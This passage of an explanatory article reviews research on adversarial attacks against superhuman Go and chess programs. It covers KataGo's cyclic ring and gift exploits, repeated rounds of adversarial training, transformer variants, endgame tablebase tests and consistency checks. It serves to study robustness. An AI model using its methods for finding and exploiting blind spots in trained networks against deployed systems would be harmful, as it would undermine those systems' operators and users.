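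Passing reports of liberties from stone to stone works for a group that branches like a tree, because every report starts at the end of a branch and each liberty is counted once. A ring has no ends, so reports can keep circling. Suppose a ring of 24 stones has three liberties and reports move one stone per layer. After 24 layers a report has gone all the way round, and unless something marks where it started, the network adds the same three liberties again. The total is six after two laps and nine after three, and a group with nine liberties looks very hard to capture. A program that searches connected paths makes the same error if it doesn't record which places it has visited.

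A correct method would need more of the network's capacity, and the network rarely needed one in self-play. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. Among top professionals, a notable case comes up only every few years and is usually reported in the Go news. These positions were therefore out of distribution. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common, and a few network layers are enough to cover the whole ring.

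The post's author doubted that this was the full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that in many positions breaking the ring removes the misjudgement, even if the stones inside remain surrounded and the rest of the fight stays the same. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones completed or broke the ring without changing the liberties or the best move. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. Inside the network, the difference was clearest in layer 26, in two or three of the layer's 256 channels, each of which holds one number for every point on the board. Earlier layers showed no comparable effect, though Wang and colleagues warn that the error may still originate there.

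These experiments show that the ring causes the misjudgement, but not that the network counts liberties repeatedly around it. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident in the broad account. One difficulty is that KataGo's network receives liberty counts as an input, so the error probably lies in its learned estimate of the group's safety rather than in the count itself. Another is that a later Go program built on a transformer rather than a convolutional network also lost to cyclic attacks.

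If Wu is right, the mistake doesn't fit well with the view that the network is a bundle of heuristics. Passing totals along a chain of stones is a small algorithm. It gives the right answer for tree-shaped groups of any size, anywhere on the board, including groups that never appeared in its training. It also fails consistently on a class of shapes that is easy to describe. A loose collection of memorised patterns would be more likely to fail on scattered arrangements of stones.

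### How much did more visits help?

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all these matches.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tree search | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No tree search | original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | original | 50 | 72% |

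At 4,096 visits KataGo is already far stronger than any human in ordinary play. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, and ELF OpenGo beat professionals with less than a hundredth as many. The adversary's win rate falls as visits increase, though the last two figures, 82 and 72 per cent, come from only 50 games each. A standard 95 per cent interval for 36 wins in 50 is about 58 to 84 per cent, so the drop from 82 to 72 could be chance, but the drop from 97 per cent could not.

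Few of these games were close. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists eight sample games against an opponent using 10 million visits. The adversary won six of them, by 89.5 to 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5 points. The adversary gains a large part of the board if the capture succeeds, but has given most of the board away if it fails.

Letting the adversary calculate further ahead by giving it more than 600 visits didn't help and may have made it slightly weaker. It seems to win by steering KataGo into the right kind of position.

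### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues next tried the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero (not the chess program Leela) and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat either program, and the adversary was choosing its moves as if it were playing KataGo. Wu directly examined the networks of both programs and a third, MiniGo, and found that all three badly misjudged rings. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary by the team, reports a similar blind spot in the Chinese program FineArt. The adversary therefore probably won so few games because it had only practised luring KataGo.

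Pelrine's results support this reading. He had studied the adversary's games and followed the same plan, with no computer help during play. The plan was to build a small group for the program to surround, surround the resulting ring from outside, and make the capture certain before the program defended. He also had to secure enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

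Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program open to challengers on the Go server KGS. In the game he lost, he captured the ring but was too far behind to win. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough for a top professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since repeated the attack against several programs. Because a human can learn the plan and adapt it to a new program, KataGo's losses can't depend on a fixed sequence of moves or an exact arrangement of stones that only a computer could find.

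The adversaries are poor players. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. He beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points in both games. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games against the public on KGS and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

These results form a circle, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, any professional would beat Tony Wang, a beginner, and Wang beats the adversary. The adversary's score of 97.3 per cent against KataGo at 4,096 visits corresponds to an Elo lead of about 620 points. KataGo rates above 4500 at that setting, so the adversary would have to rate above 5100, more than 1,200 points above the best human, even though it loses to a beginner. If it had found a generally better way to play Go, it would have beaten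 Wang easily. It wins only when its opponent misjudges rings, and even a novice can see that a ring is in trouble.

This argument has one weakness. When the adversary played humans, it still used KataGo's network to predict their replies, so its model of its opponents was wrong. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have changed much, since the adversary did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo. Its poor opening moves also support this view, because they would give any competent player the advantage.

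Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind had used a similar method against a different program. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), they trained an opponent against a reconstruction of AlphaZero, also using the victim's own policy in the opponent's search and gradually raising the victim's search budget. Their opponent won 90 per cent of its Go games against AlphaZero without tree search and 65 per cent against AlphaZero with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues' estimates of that victim's strength, based on its results against other programs, range from about the top 300 humans to slightly superhuman. The result shows that KataGo isn't the only program of this type that a specially trained opponent can beat. The paper gives little detail on how the wins came about, so it tells us less about what such networks learn.

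### KataGo was searching

KataGo lost at 4,096 visits and above, with its tree search running normally. Its value network rated the ring as safe, so the search was unlikely to spend many visits on defending it. It is therefore useful to know how far ahead the danger lay, which Wang and colleagues measured.

Researchers examined 25 games that an earlier version of the adversary had won against KataGo with 1,600 visits. In each game, they found the last position from which KataGo could still have won and counted the moves from there to the fastest capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 moves. In 25 games that the finished adversary won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4, and no count was below five. Training against stronger search had apparently taught the adversary to set traps that take more moves to complete.

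Wang and colleagues took six positions from games against KataGo at 1,600 visits, each only three moves before the capture, and gave them to KataGo again with more visits. At 5,000 visits, it still chose a losing move in all six. It found a correct move in two at 50,000 visits and in five at 500,000. The last position needed between 1 million and 2.5 million visits. In five other positions, from games KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move, it still played a losing move after 1 billion visits.

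The three-move traps are the best evidence here against useful look-ahead inside the network. Captured stones leave the board, so a network that followed the right line for three moves would have reached the capture and would not have needed to estimate whether the ring was safe. A network that did this reliably would have given the saving move a high prior, and a few thousand visits should then have been plenty for the search to find it. In these positions the network either didn't look ahead or looked along other lines. The longer traps are weaker evidence, since they may have been too deep for the network's look-ahead to reach the capture.

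The defeats also cannot show that the network has no search procedure of its own. If a search inside the network relied on the same judgement of rings, it could miss the same captures that KataGo's tree search missed.

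## Why does training against the attack leave similar attacks open?

A hand-written rule stopped the pass attack. Rings need judgement, because some are safe and others aren't, so KataGo's network has to learn about them from games. How well that learning carries over to other rings is evidence of what the network knew before. If it judged groups by a general method that had a single error, practice on some rings should correct its judgement of most others. If it relied on many separate patterns, practice should help mainly with similar rings. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* described much the same two possibilities in 2023. Either KataGo had one or two bugs that further training could fix, or it had so many misjudgements that a new adversary could always find another.

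*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them. The first was the cyclic positions that KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already added to the program's training. For the second, the researchers put a KataGo network through nine rounds of training against ever-newer adversaries. For the third, they built a Go program around a transformer instead of a convolutional network.

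| Network attacked | Adversary | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Adversary's training computation, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift attack | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic, larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, from the ninth round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
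| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, trained separately | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Transformer | cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The visits are those of the program under attack, and the adversary always had 600. The last column includes the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

One standard Tseng and colleagues used was whether a program loses through blunders that a human wouldn't make. Rings are an easy test of this. The adversary's group inside the ring has few liberties, so the defender can capture it before losing the ring. An amateur who takes over at the right moment can do this practically every time.

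### Practice positions in KataGo's own training

Since December 2022, Wu has started a small share of KataGo's self-play games from positions that contain a ring. The share was 0.08 per cent at first and grew to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players found other configurations. After two months, Wu reported on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that the network's predictions had shifted dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving, though some kinds of ring were harder for it to learn.

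The retrained networks beat the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then continued training that adversary, and it won 47 per cent of its games against KataGo's May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues did the same against the December 2023 network and reached 65 per cent at the same number of visits. Their adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. They suspect that training on the practice positions had protected the network against many variants of the attack, leaving fewer that still worked.

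In February 2024 Wu added positions from this adversary's games to KataGo's training data. The adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3 per cent against the May 2024 network. But another adversary, fine-tuned for only 293 V100 GPU-days, beat the same network in 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. It lures KataGo into building a longer, larger ring.

The weakness to large rings existed before Wu's additions, and practice on other rings hadn't removed it. The large-ring adversary also won 35 per cent of its games against the older December network at 65,536 visits, more than the 27 per cent won by the adversary trained specifically for that network.

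Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had beaten several programs with the original attack, tried both new versions against the December network without computer help. He needed more than 20 attempts to succeed with the narrow version at 512 visits, but succeeded with the large ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also wanted to find weaknesses other than rings, so they started one adversary from an early stage of the original adversary's training, before the original had learned to use rings. Training against the December 2023 network, the new adversary learned what they call the gift attack. This attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would repeat an earlier position of the whole board.

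The adversary first sets up a shape in which KataGo has one stone that seems harmless. KataGo needlessly adds a second stone beside it, and the adversary captures both by placing a single stone. KataGo now needs to capture that stone, but the superko rule forbids it because doing so would restore the position from before KataGo added its second stone. As a result, a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life, and KataGo loses heavily.

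The mistake is odd because KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. The gift would gain nothing even without the rule. Wu found that the network's raw output in these positions hardly depends on which version of the superko rule applies. He points out that similar shapes are fairly common in ordinary games, where a different order of moves usually makes them harmless. The rule almost never changes the best move, so the network probably learned that the shape is safe without learning the exception.

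The punishment comes only two or three moves after the gift, and both the policy network and the value network miss it, as one would expect if they relied on a bundle of heuristics. But a network that looked ahead while ignoring superko would also miss it, because it would treat the stone as recapturable. Wu's finding is consistent with both explanations.

The attack works less well when KataGo searches more, and the adversary's win rate drops sharply above about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could carry it out against KataGo at one visit but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512. He and his colleagues think the attack is difficult because KataGo has to examine the relevant part of the board enough to choose the gift, but not enough to find the reply. After Wu added gift positions to KataGo's training, this adversary lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues didn't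 train a new gift adversary against that network, so variants of the attack may still work.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Perhaps the hand-made positions covered too few kinds of ring. To widen the range, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and the cyclic adversary in turn, starting with the original version of each. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo until it won most of its games or used up its computing budget.

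KataGo learned each defence quickly. With 256 visits, it soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it was training on, though it rarely reached 100 per cent. The adversaries then moved to other versions of the trap:

- In the first round, the adversary put a small living group inside the ring.
- In the second, the inner group became very large.
- In rounds four to six, the adversary claimed territory of its own and let KataGo invade it. The invasion cut off part of the territory and completed the ring.
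- In rounds seven and eight, the inner group contained kos, shapes in which the players can take turns capturing a single stone.
- In the ninth, the adversary made a small diamond of stones, which KataGo surrounded with a square.

A human who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against all of them. KataGo had trained on the original attack and eight rounds of new variants, yet it still lost to the ninth round's adversary in 59 per cent of games when it searched with 4,096 visits, and in 42 per cent when it searched with 65,536. That adversary had never trained against KataGo using more than 512 visits.

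With at least 16 visits, KataGo typically beat the adversary it had just trained on and all the earlier ones. The games from every earlier round were still in its training data, which probably helped. It accumulated defences, but together they didn't cover the next variant. A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* had predicted a different failure, in which KataGo would forget its earlier defences. He suggested that if a network can't recognise rings in general, it might learn to avoid them in one corner, forget that lesson once the adversary moved to another corner, and repeat this cycle forever.

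The ninth adversary also beat the December 2023 network, which it had never played in training, in 66 per cent of games at 256 visits and 36 per cent at 4,096. Two networks with different training histories therefore shared a weakness that neither set of practice games had removed.

Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against the final KataGo network alone, to check whether the result depended on this particular sequence of opponents. One started from the early stage that hadn't yet used rings, and still learned to use them. It leads KataGo to build a ring with gaps that are normally safe, because if the opponent plays on one side of a gap, KataGo can connect on the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to cut through a gap. KataGo connects, which uses up a liberty it needed, and loses the whole ring. It could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many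 adversary stones with only one liberty left.

This adversary won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The second won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. The nine rounds had therefore protected KataGo when it searched more, but the ninth adversary's results show that the protection was incomplete.

Defending against known attacks took much less compute than finding them. Over the nine rounds, KataGo's training took 282 V100 days and the adversaries' training took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The defense also weakened KataGo only slightly. At 4,096 visits, the final network was about 107 Elo points below the original and still far stronger than any human. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The main obstacle is the compute needed to find those attacks, unless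 somebody finds a way for the program to learn more from each one.

### A network that isn't convolutional

Wu's explanation of the original attack relied partly on KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. A transformer can pass information between any two parts of the board in a single layer. When people asked Wu in 2023 whether a transformer would do better, he said he had no idea.

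Tseng and colleagues built a vision transformer with 16 layers and trained it entirely on its own self-play games. They estimate that it was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits and superhuman at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals. An adversary fine-tuned against it won 78 per cent of its games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which loses to beginners, won 2.5 per cent at 512 visits with no further training.

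The share of computation in the table is large because the transformer was trained for only 563 V100 days and most of the adversary's computation went into the original attack on KataGo, so it doesn't mean that the transformer was hard to attack. The fine-tuning took 409 V100 days.

The researchers also constructed a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning and White had a ring. Over ten trials at 512 visits, the transformer program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 per cent. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate fell to 1.7 per cent, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, it also judged the original position correctly. The mistake on such a small board makes it less likely that the program fails because 16 layers are too few to analyse a large ring on a full board.

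As a further check, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in the same way. The adversary designed for the transformer beat this network too, so the weakness it exploited isn't peculiar to transformers.

Architecture may still affect how severe the weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In a test based on 24 games with ring patterns, the original adversary's success rate fell from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. But this test used an existing adversary, and KataGo's training on practice positions had also stopped an existing adversary before new ones beat it.

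### Why does the lesson stay so narrow?

Wu's theory is that the network adds up liberties from stone to stone, so it counts the same ones repeatedly when the stones form a ring. The correct method is to count each empty point next to the group once. That requires keeping track of which points have already been counted, so the faulty method is easier to compute.

A post in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* gives a reason, besides the rarity of large rings, why self-play seldom corrects the network's overestimate of their safety. When a ring does arise in an ordinary game, it often has enough liberties or eyes to live, so the network still gets the right result.

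The transformer experiment rules out convolution as the sole cause, but it is consistent with most of Wu's account. A transformer could also learn a faulty method of counting if that method is easier to learn and almost always right. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only itself may never explore the positions that would expose its errors.

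Narrow self-play explains why the weakness arose, but not why it survived nine rounds in which KataGo faced rings constantly. Wu attributes its survival to the enormous number of tactical varieties of rings. A ring may be large or small, with or without an eye. The group inside may be alive or dead, each group may have many liberties or few, and there may be a ko or even a second ring inside the first. Ordinary fights between groups vary just as much, but millions of self-play games cover them well. An adversary uses one or two varieties that work and gains little from finding more, so training against it covers only a small part of the range.

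This looks more like a bundle of heuristics than a general procedure for counting liberties. A program that counted every liberty once would still have to work out eyes and kos, but it wouldn't miscount just because the group inside a ring had changed shape. Still, the original network may have had a faulty general rule of the kind Wu describes. Further training could have left that rule in place and added exceptions for particular shapes, if small exceptions were easier to learn than a new way of counting. The experiments can't show whether this happened, because they tested the networks' play and evaluations rather than their internal computation.

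The repeated failures are good evidence that the network's knowledge of which groups are safe doesn't generalise across rings, but only weak evidence about search. As with the original attack, an internal search that relied on the same evaluation of rings would miss the same captures. If that evaluation had no feature that distinguished a ring from other groups, training might correct it one shape at a time, whether or not the network also searched.

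### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has become stronger since these experiments. In May 2024 its developers released the first of a series of larger networks, but Tseng and colleagues didn't test it because their modified version of the program couldn't run it. In April 2026 KataGo's training site added a still larger network, which a contributor trained with support from the company ZhiziGo, and it now has the highest reliable rating there. Transformer networks for KataGo also came out in 2026. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they misread complicated fights less often.

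Nobody appears to have published a test of the 2025 and 2026 networks against newly trained adversaries. These networks probably still have weaknesses of this kind, since Tseng and colleagues found a successful attack on every defended network they tried. Greater playing strength alone is unlikely to have removed the weaknesses, because the transformer and the small convolutional network that the researchers trained both became more vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary as they got better at Go.

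## When does tree search correct the network's errors?

The pass attack fails once KataGo searches with a few dozen visits, while ring captures still work when it uses millions. Much of the difference depends on whether the policy network or the value network is wrong. Under the PUCT rule, the policy network's prior for a move loses influence as the move collects visits, so a bad prior usually only delays the search in finding the right move. If the value network is wrong, more visits help only when they reach positions that it judges more accurately, or positions where the rules settle the result.

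### Endgames with known answers

Researchers can measure how often search corrects an error only in positions whose true result they know. Chess endgames provide millions of these, because databases called tablebases record the result of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, including kings. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, ran Leela on every non-trivial endgame with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that only delayed a win counted as correct.

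They compared a strong network, Leela's best up to May 2021, with a weak one from early in training. The table gives the number of mistakes in the four-piece endgames, where each side has a king and one other piece. "Alone" means Leela played the policy network's first choice.

| Endgame | Positions | Weak network alone | Weak, 400 simulations | Strong network alone | Strong, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
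| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |

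In queen-against-rook endgames, the strong network alone made a mistake in about one position in 400, and search reduced this to about one in 34,000. Over all six endgames, a search of 400 simulations removed 98.5 per cent of the strong network's mistakes but only 92 per cent of the weak network's. A better network makes fewer mistakes and also guides the search better, so the search corrects a larger share of them.

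In *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) sorted the positions by what they call decision depth. For a won position, this is the number of single moves to checkmate with best play. For a drawn position, it is the length of the longest checkmate that a losing move would allow. They found that the policy network alone made some blunders at very low depths, but even a small search removed every mistake at depths below 35.

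Without search, the error rate was higher at depths with fewer positions. In a thesis with the same title as the paper, Haque (2021) found that accuracy was more closely related to the number of positions at a depth than to the depth itself. If the network worked out these endgames by looking ahead, short wins should be easier for it than long ones. The pattern fits better with the network having learned rules from examples. However, a tablebase lists every legal position once, so it can't be used to determine how often each kind came up in self-play. Haque and colleagues left that count for later work.

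Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, extended the tests to Stockfish 15.1 and to a 1 per cent sample of six five-piece endgames. Stockfish has no policy network, so they compared the moves each engine chose using its network without search. Leela made mistakes in 1.32 per cent of the won positions and 1.07 per cent of the drawn ones, and Stockfish in 1.47 and 1.67 per cent. Some of the mistakes were crude. When White had a queen and a rook against a pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87 per cent of the 2,388 won positions that Stockfish got wrong, compared with 57.5 per cent of the positions it played correctly.

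Sadmine and colleagues gave both engines 400 nodes in four of the sets where the engines had differed most. Both made far fewer mistakes, and the gap between them narrowed. The absolute error rates should be treated with some caution, because the researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850, well below full strength. Their Leela missed 173 wins with a queen against a bare king, an endgame in which the earlier strong network had missed none.

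### A king move that only draws

One of Leela's mistakes illustrates how a wrong value misleads the search. The side to move can win with either of two king moves, Kd3 or Kd5, while a third, Kc3, only draws. The strong network gave these outputs:

| Move | True result | Prior | Value after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kc3 | draw | 0.3229 | 0.9144 |
| Kd3 | win | 0.2838 | 0.8501 |
| Kd5 | win | 0.2776 | 0.3855 |

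An accurate network would have given Kc3 a value near zero. Instead, Kc3 starts ahead on both prior and value. To see what that does to the search, suppose that the averages stay at these first values, that C is 1 and that no other move matters. After 1,600 simulations, √N(s) is 40. The PUCT rule always picks the move with the highest score, which keeps the scores close together. The scores of the two leading moves are about equal when Kc3 has 1,426 visits and Kd3 has 154, with the other 20 going to Kd5:

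Kc3: 0.9144 + 0.3229 × 40 / 1,427 ≈ 0.923

Kd3: 0.8501 + 0.2838 × 40 / 155 ≈ 0.923

A difference of only 0.064 in value gives the drawing move nine times as many visits as the winning one. The priors hardly matter by this stage.

In the real search, the averages change as the tree grows. Kc3's average stayed the highest for about 6,000 simulations, while Kd3's gradually caught up and then kept improving. Leela still chose Kc3 for some time afterwards because it plays the move with the most visits, and Kc3 had a large lead. It switched to a winning move at about 12,000 simulations, roughly as expected if Kc3 received most of the first 6,000 visits and Kd3 most of the next 6,000.

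Haque and colleagues describe three other positions that help to separate the effects of the two networks:

| Winning move (prior, value) | Drawing move (prior, value) | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Qg1 (0.0974, 0.3477) | Qa1 (0.1065, 0.0067) | right after a few simulations |
| Kb5 (0.0728, 0.2707) | Kd6 (0.0702, 0.2834) | wrong at first, then right |
| d4 (0.3563, 0.1053) | Kb3 (0.3480, 0.1457) | wrong up to 1,600 simulations, right from 2,700 |

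In the first position the prior was wrong, but the value network rated the winning move clearly higher, so the search needed almost no time to correct the error. In the other two the policy network already favored the right move, and a small search replaced it with a worse one. The average value for d4 stayed low until about 2,200 simulations, then jumped when the tree became deep enough to confirm the win. Haque concludes that if the value errors below a move are consistently large, searching gives a worse result than not searching.

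Researchers have known since the 1980s that deeper search can make decisions worse in some artificial games. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reviews this work. The effect is strongest when each position offers many moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values and the evaluation function has only a few possible outputs. It isn't widespread in real games, though it can occur in parts of chess. In the endgames that Haque and colleagues analysed, a deep enough search overcame the network's errors.

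### Harmless stones in Go

No tablebase covers full-size Go, so Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for mistakes a person could recognise. They added either one stone or one stone of each colour to positions from real games. Each stone had to lie inside territory that already belonged to one side, and playing it had to be worth no more than passing. A good player would therefore make the same move with or without the extra stones.

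The researchers used KataGo's 40-block network, searching with 800 simulations, as the reference. Its estimate of the winning chances could differ by at most 10 percentage points between the original and altered positions. Since the extra stones might cause errors in the reference too, the researchers forced its search to include the best move from the original position. An attack on the value succeeded if the program being tested evaluated the original position correctly but was wrong by at least 50 percentage points on the altered one. An attack on the move succeeded if that program switched from a good move to one that lowered its winning chances by at least 50 percentage points.

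Lan and colleagues first attacked the networks of four Go programs without search, using 99 games. With up to two added stones, they found a wrong value in 98 to 100 per cent of the games, depending on the program, and a wrong move in 92 to 97 per cent. They then tested KataGo with some search on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games.

| KataGo's simulations | Wrong value, up to two stones | Wrong move, one stone | Wrong move, up to two stones |
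|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 21% | 68% |

These percentages give the share of games in which the attack found at least one bad position, rather than the program's error rate, and each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average. They mean that such positions almost always exist for a program with little search. Fifty simulations is well below the roughly 128 that KataGo's 2022 network needed to become superhuman. The attack's success rates fall steeply between 25 and 50 simulations, so normal match settings would probably remove many of these mistakes, though Lan and colleagues show a mistake at 100 simulations.

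Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They agreed that the added stones were meaningless in all of them, quickly in 90 per cent of cases and after some discussion in the rest. They could recognise every wrong move chosen by a network alone as a mistake, but only 70 per cent of those chosen with search. Search tends to avoid the crudest blunders, so the mistakes that remain are harder for people to recognise.

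Part of the weakness came from the order of the moves. These networks receive the recent moves as input along with the board, and the added stones appeared as the most recent ones. Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's policy output with its output for a version of the record that ended in different moves. This reduced the success rate of the attack on the network's move from 84 to 58 per cent of games with one added stone, and from 100 to 89 per cent with up to two. The network had apparently learned to give great weight to the last move, which is useful in an ordinary game because that move often needs an answer.

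Lan and colleagues found such positions but couldn't steer KataGo into them during a game. Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary later steered it into them using rings of stones.

### Judging the same position twice

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found a way to detect errors without a judge. If two positions must have the same value and Leela evaluates them differently, at least one evaluation is wrong. They used four checks:

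- Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights changes nothing.
- Swapping the two sides' positions, and the player to move, changes nothing.
- When a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the evaluation.
- Playing the move that Leela recommends should hardly change the evaluation either.

Fluri and colleagues ran the first check on 200,000 randomly generated positions and the others on 400,000 positions from master games. Leela searched 400 nodes for each evaluation and scored positions from −1 to +1. Its evaluations differed by more than 0.5 for 0.09 per cent of the rotated or reflected boards, 0.03 per cent of the recommended moves, 0.01 per cent of the forced moves and less than 0.01 per cent of the swapped positions. The rate for rotated or reflected boards is the highest partly because they took the largest difference among several versions of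 each board.

Large errors were therefore rare, but some were severe. In one position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68 per cent and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could force checkmate.

Fluri and colleagues repeated the check on recommended moves with different amounts of search:

| Nodes | Differences above 0.1 | Differences above 0.5 |
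|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 7.7% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 0.5% | under 0.01% |

The first 100 nodes cut the large differences by a factor of about 45, but progress was slower after that. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, reduced the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. For differences above 0.1, the factor was about 5. If that trend continued, reducing these differences a hundredfold would take about 330 times as much search.

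Some failures are also worse than those random sampling finds. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the positions that gave the largest differences. Against Leela with 1,600 nodes, it found differences above 0.5 in 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of the positions it examined, compared with 0.05 per cent for random sampling.

A test on Stockfish suggests that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation. To match the strength of Leela searching 400 nodes, Stockfish needed about 81,000 nodes with its neural network and about 4.1 million with its older, hand-written evaluation. The hand-written version was more consistent, but its advantage disappeared when Fluri and colleagues cut its search to 81,000 nodes.

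Consistency checks miss any error that Leela makes in the same way on both boards. For example, it might overrate a fortress and its mirror image equally. The true error rates are therefore higher than these figures, by an unknown amount. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) has since applied rotations, reflections and colour swaps to language models that evaluate chess positions.

### When the policy and the value disagree

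AlphaZero's training loss has no term that makes the outputs of the policy and value networks agree. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) studies the consequences in three small solved games: tic-tac-toe, 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four.

In ordinary tic-tac-toe, the network's output can be compared with the correct answer in every legal position. AlphaZero soon learned to play perfectly with search, but its value network remained badly wrong in some positions, confidently predicting a loss where the player to move could win. The errors were largest in positions that training had visited rarely or never. In some of these positions, the policy network still picked the winning move.

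For the larger games, Grupen and colleagues had a trained program play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move its search rated lowest. This led to positions that training had mostly skipped. They collected endgame positions with a squared value error above 1 (the maximum is 4). They found 10,241 of these in 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe, with an average error of 2.63, and 52,768 in Connect Four, with an average of 2.36. The averages are high partly because they include only positions with large errors, but the number of such positions is striking for such simple games.

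They also measured disagreement directly. They turned the values of the positions after each move into probabilities, with higher values giving higher probabilities, and calculated how far these were from the program's ordinary move probabilities. This measure has a flaw. Suppose that a position has one winning move and four losing ones, and that both networks are perfect. The policy then gives the winning move a probability of 1, but the conversion from values gives it only

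e / (e + 4/e) ≈ 0.65

and the measure reports a disagreement of about 0.43 instead of zero. The direct comparison with known results is better evidence.

Grupen and colleagues then changed the training so that the program sometimes chose its moves by value alone. For each position, it also trained on the rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copy whose value differed most from the original's. On the difficult positions, the average value error fell from 2.63 to 1.20 in 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe and from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four. Learning to play took no longer than before. So at least part of the error came from what the program practised, and a small network could do better. But these networks were tiny compared with Leela's or KataGo's, and the study doesn't show how well the method would work for chess or Go.

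### Nim, where almost right is no help

In chess or Go, a rough judgement of a position is usually better than none. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) studies Nim, where this isn't true. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winner depends on the heap sizes written in binary. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win by making the number in every column even.

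Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
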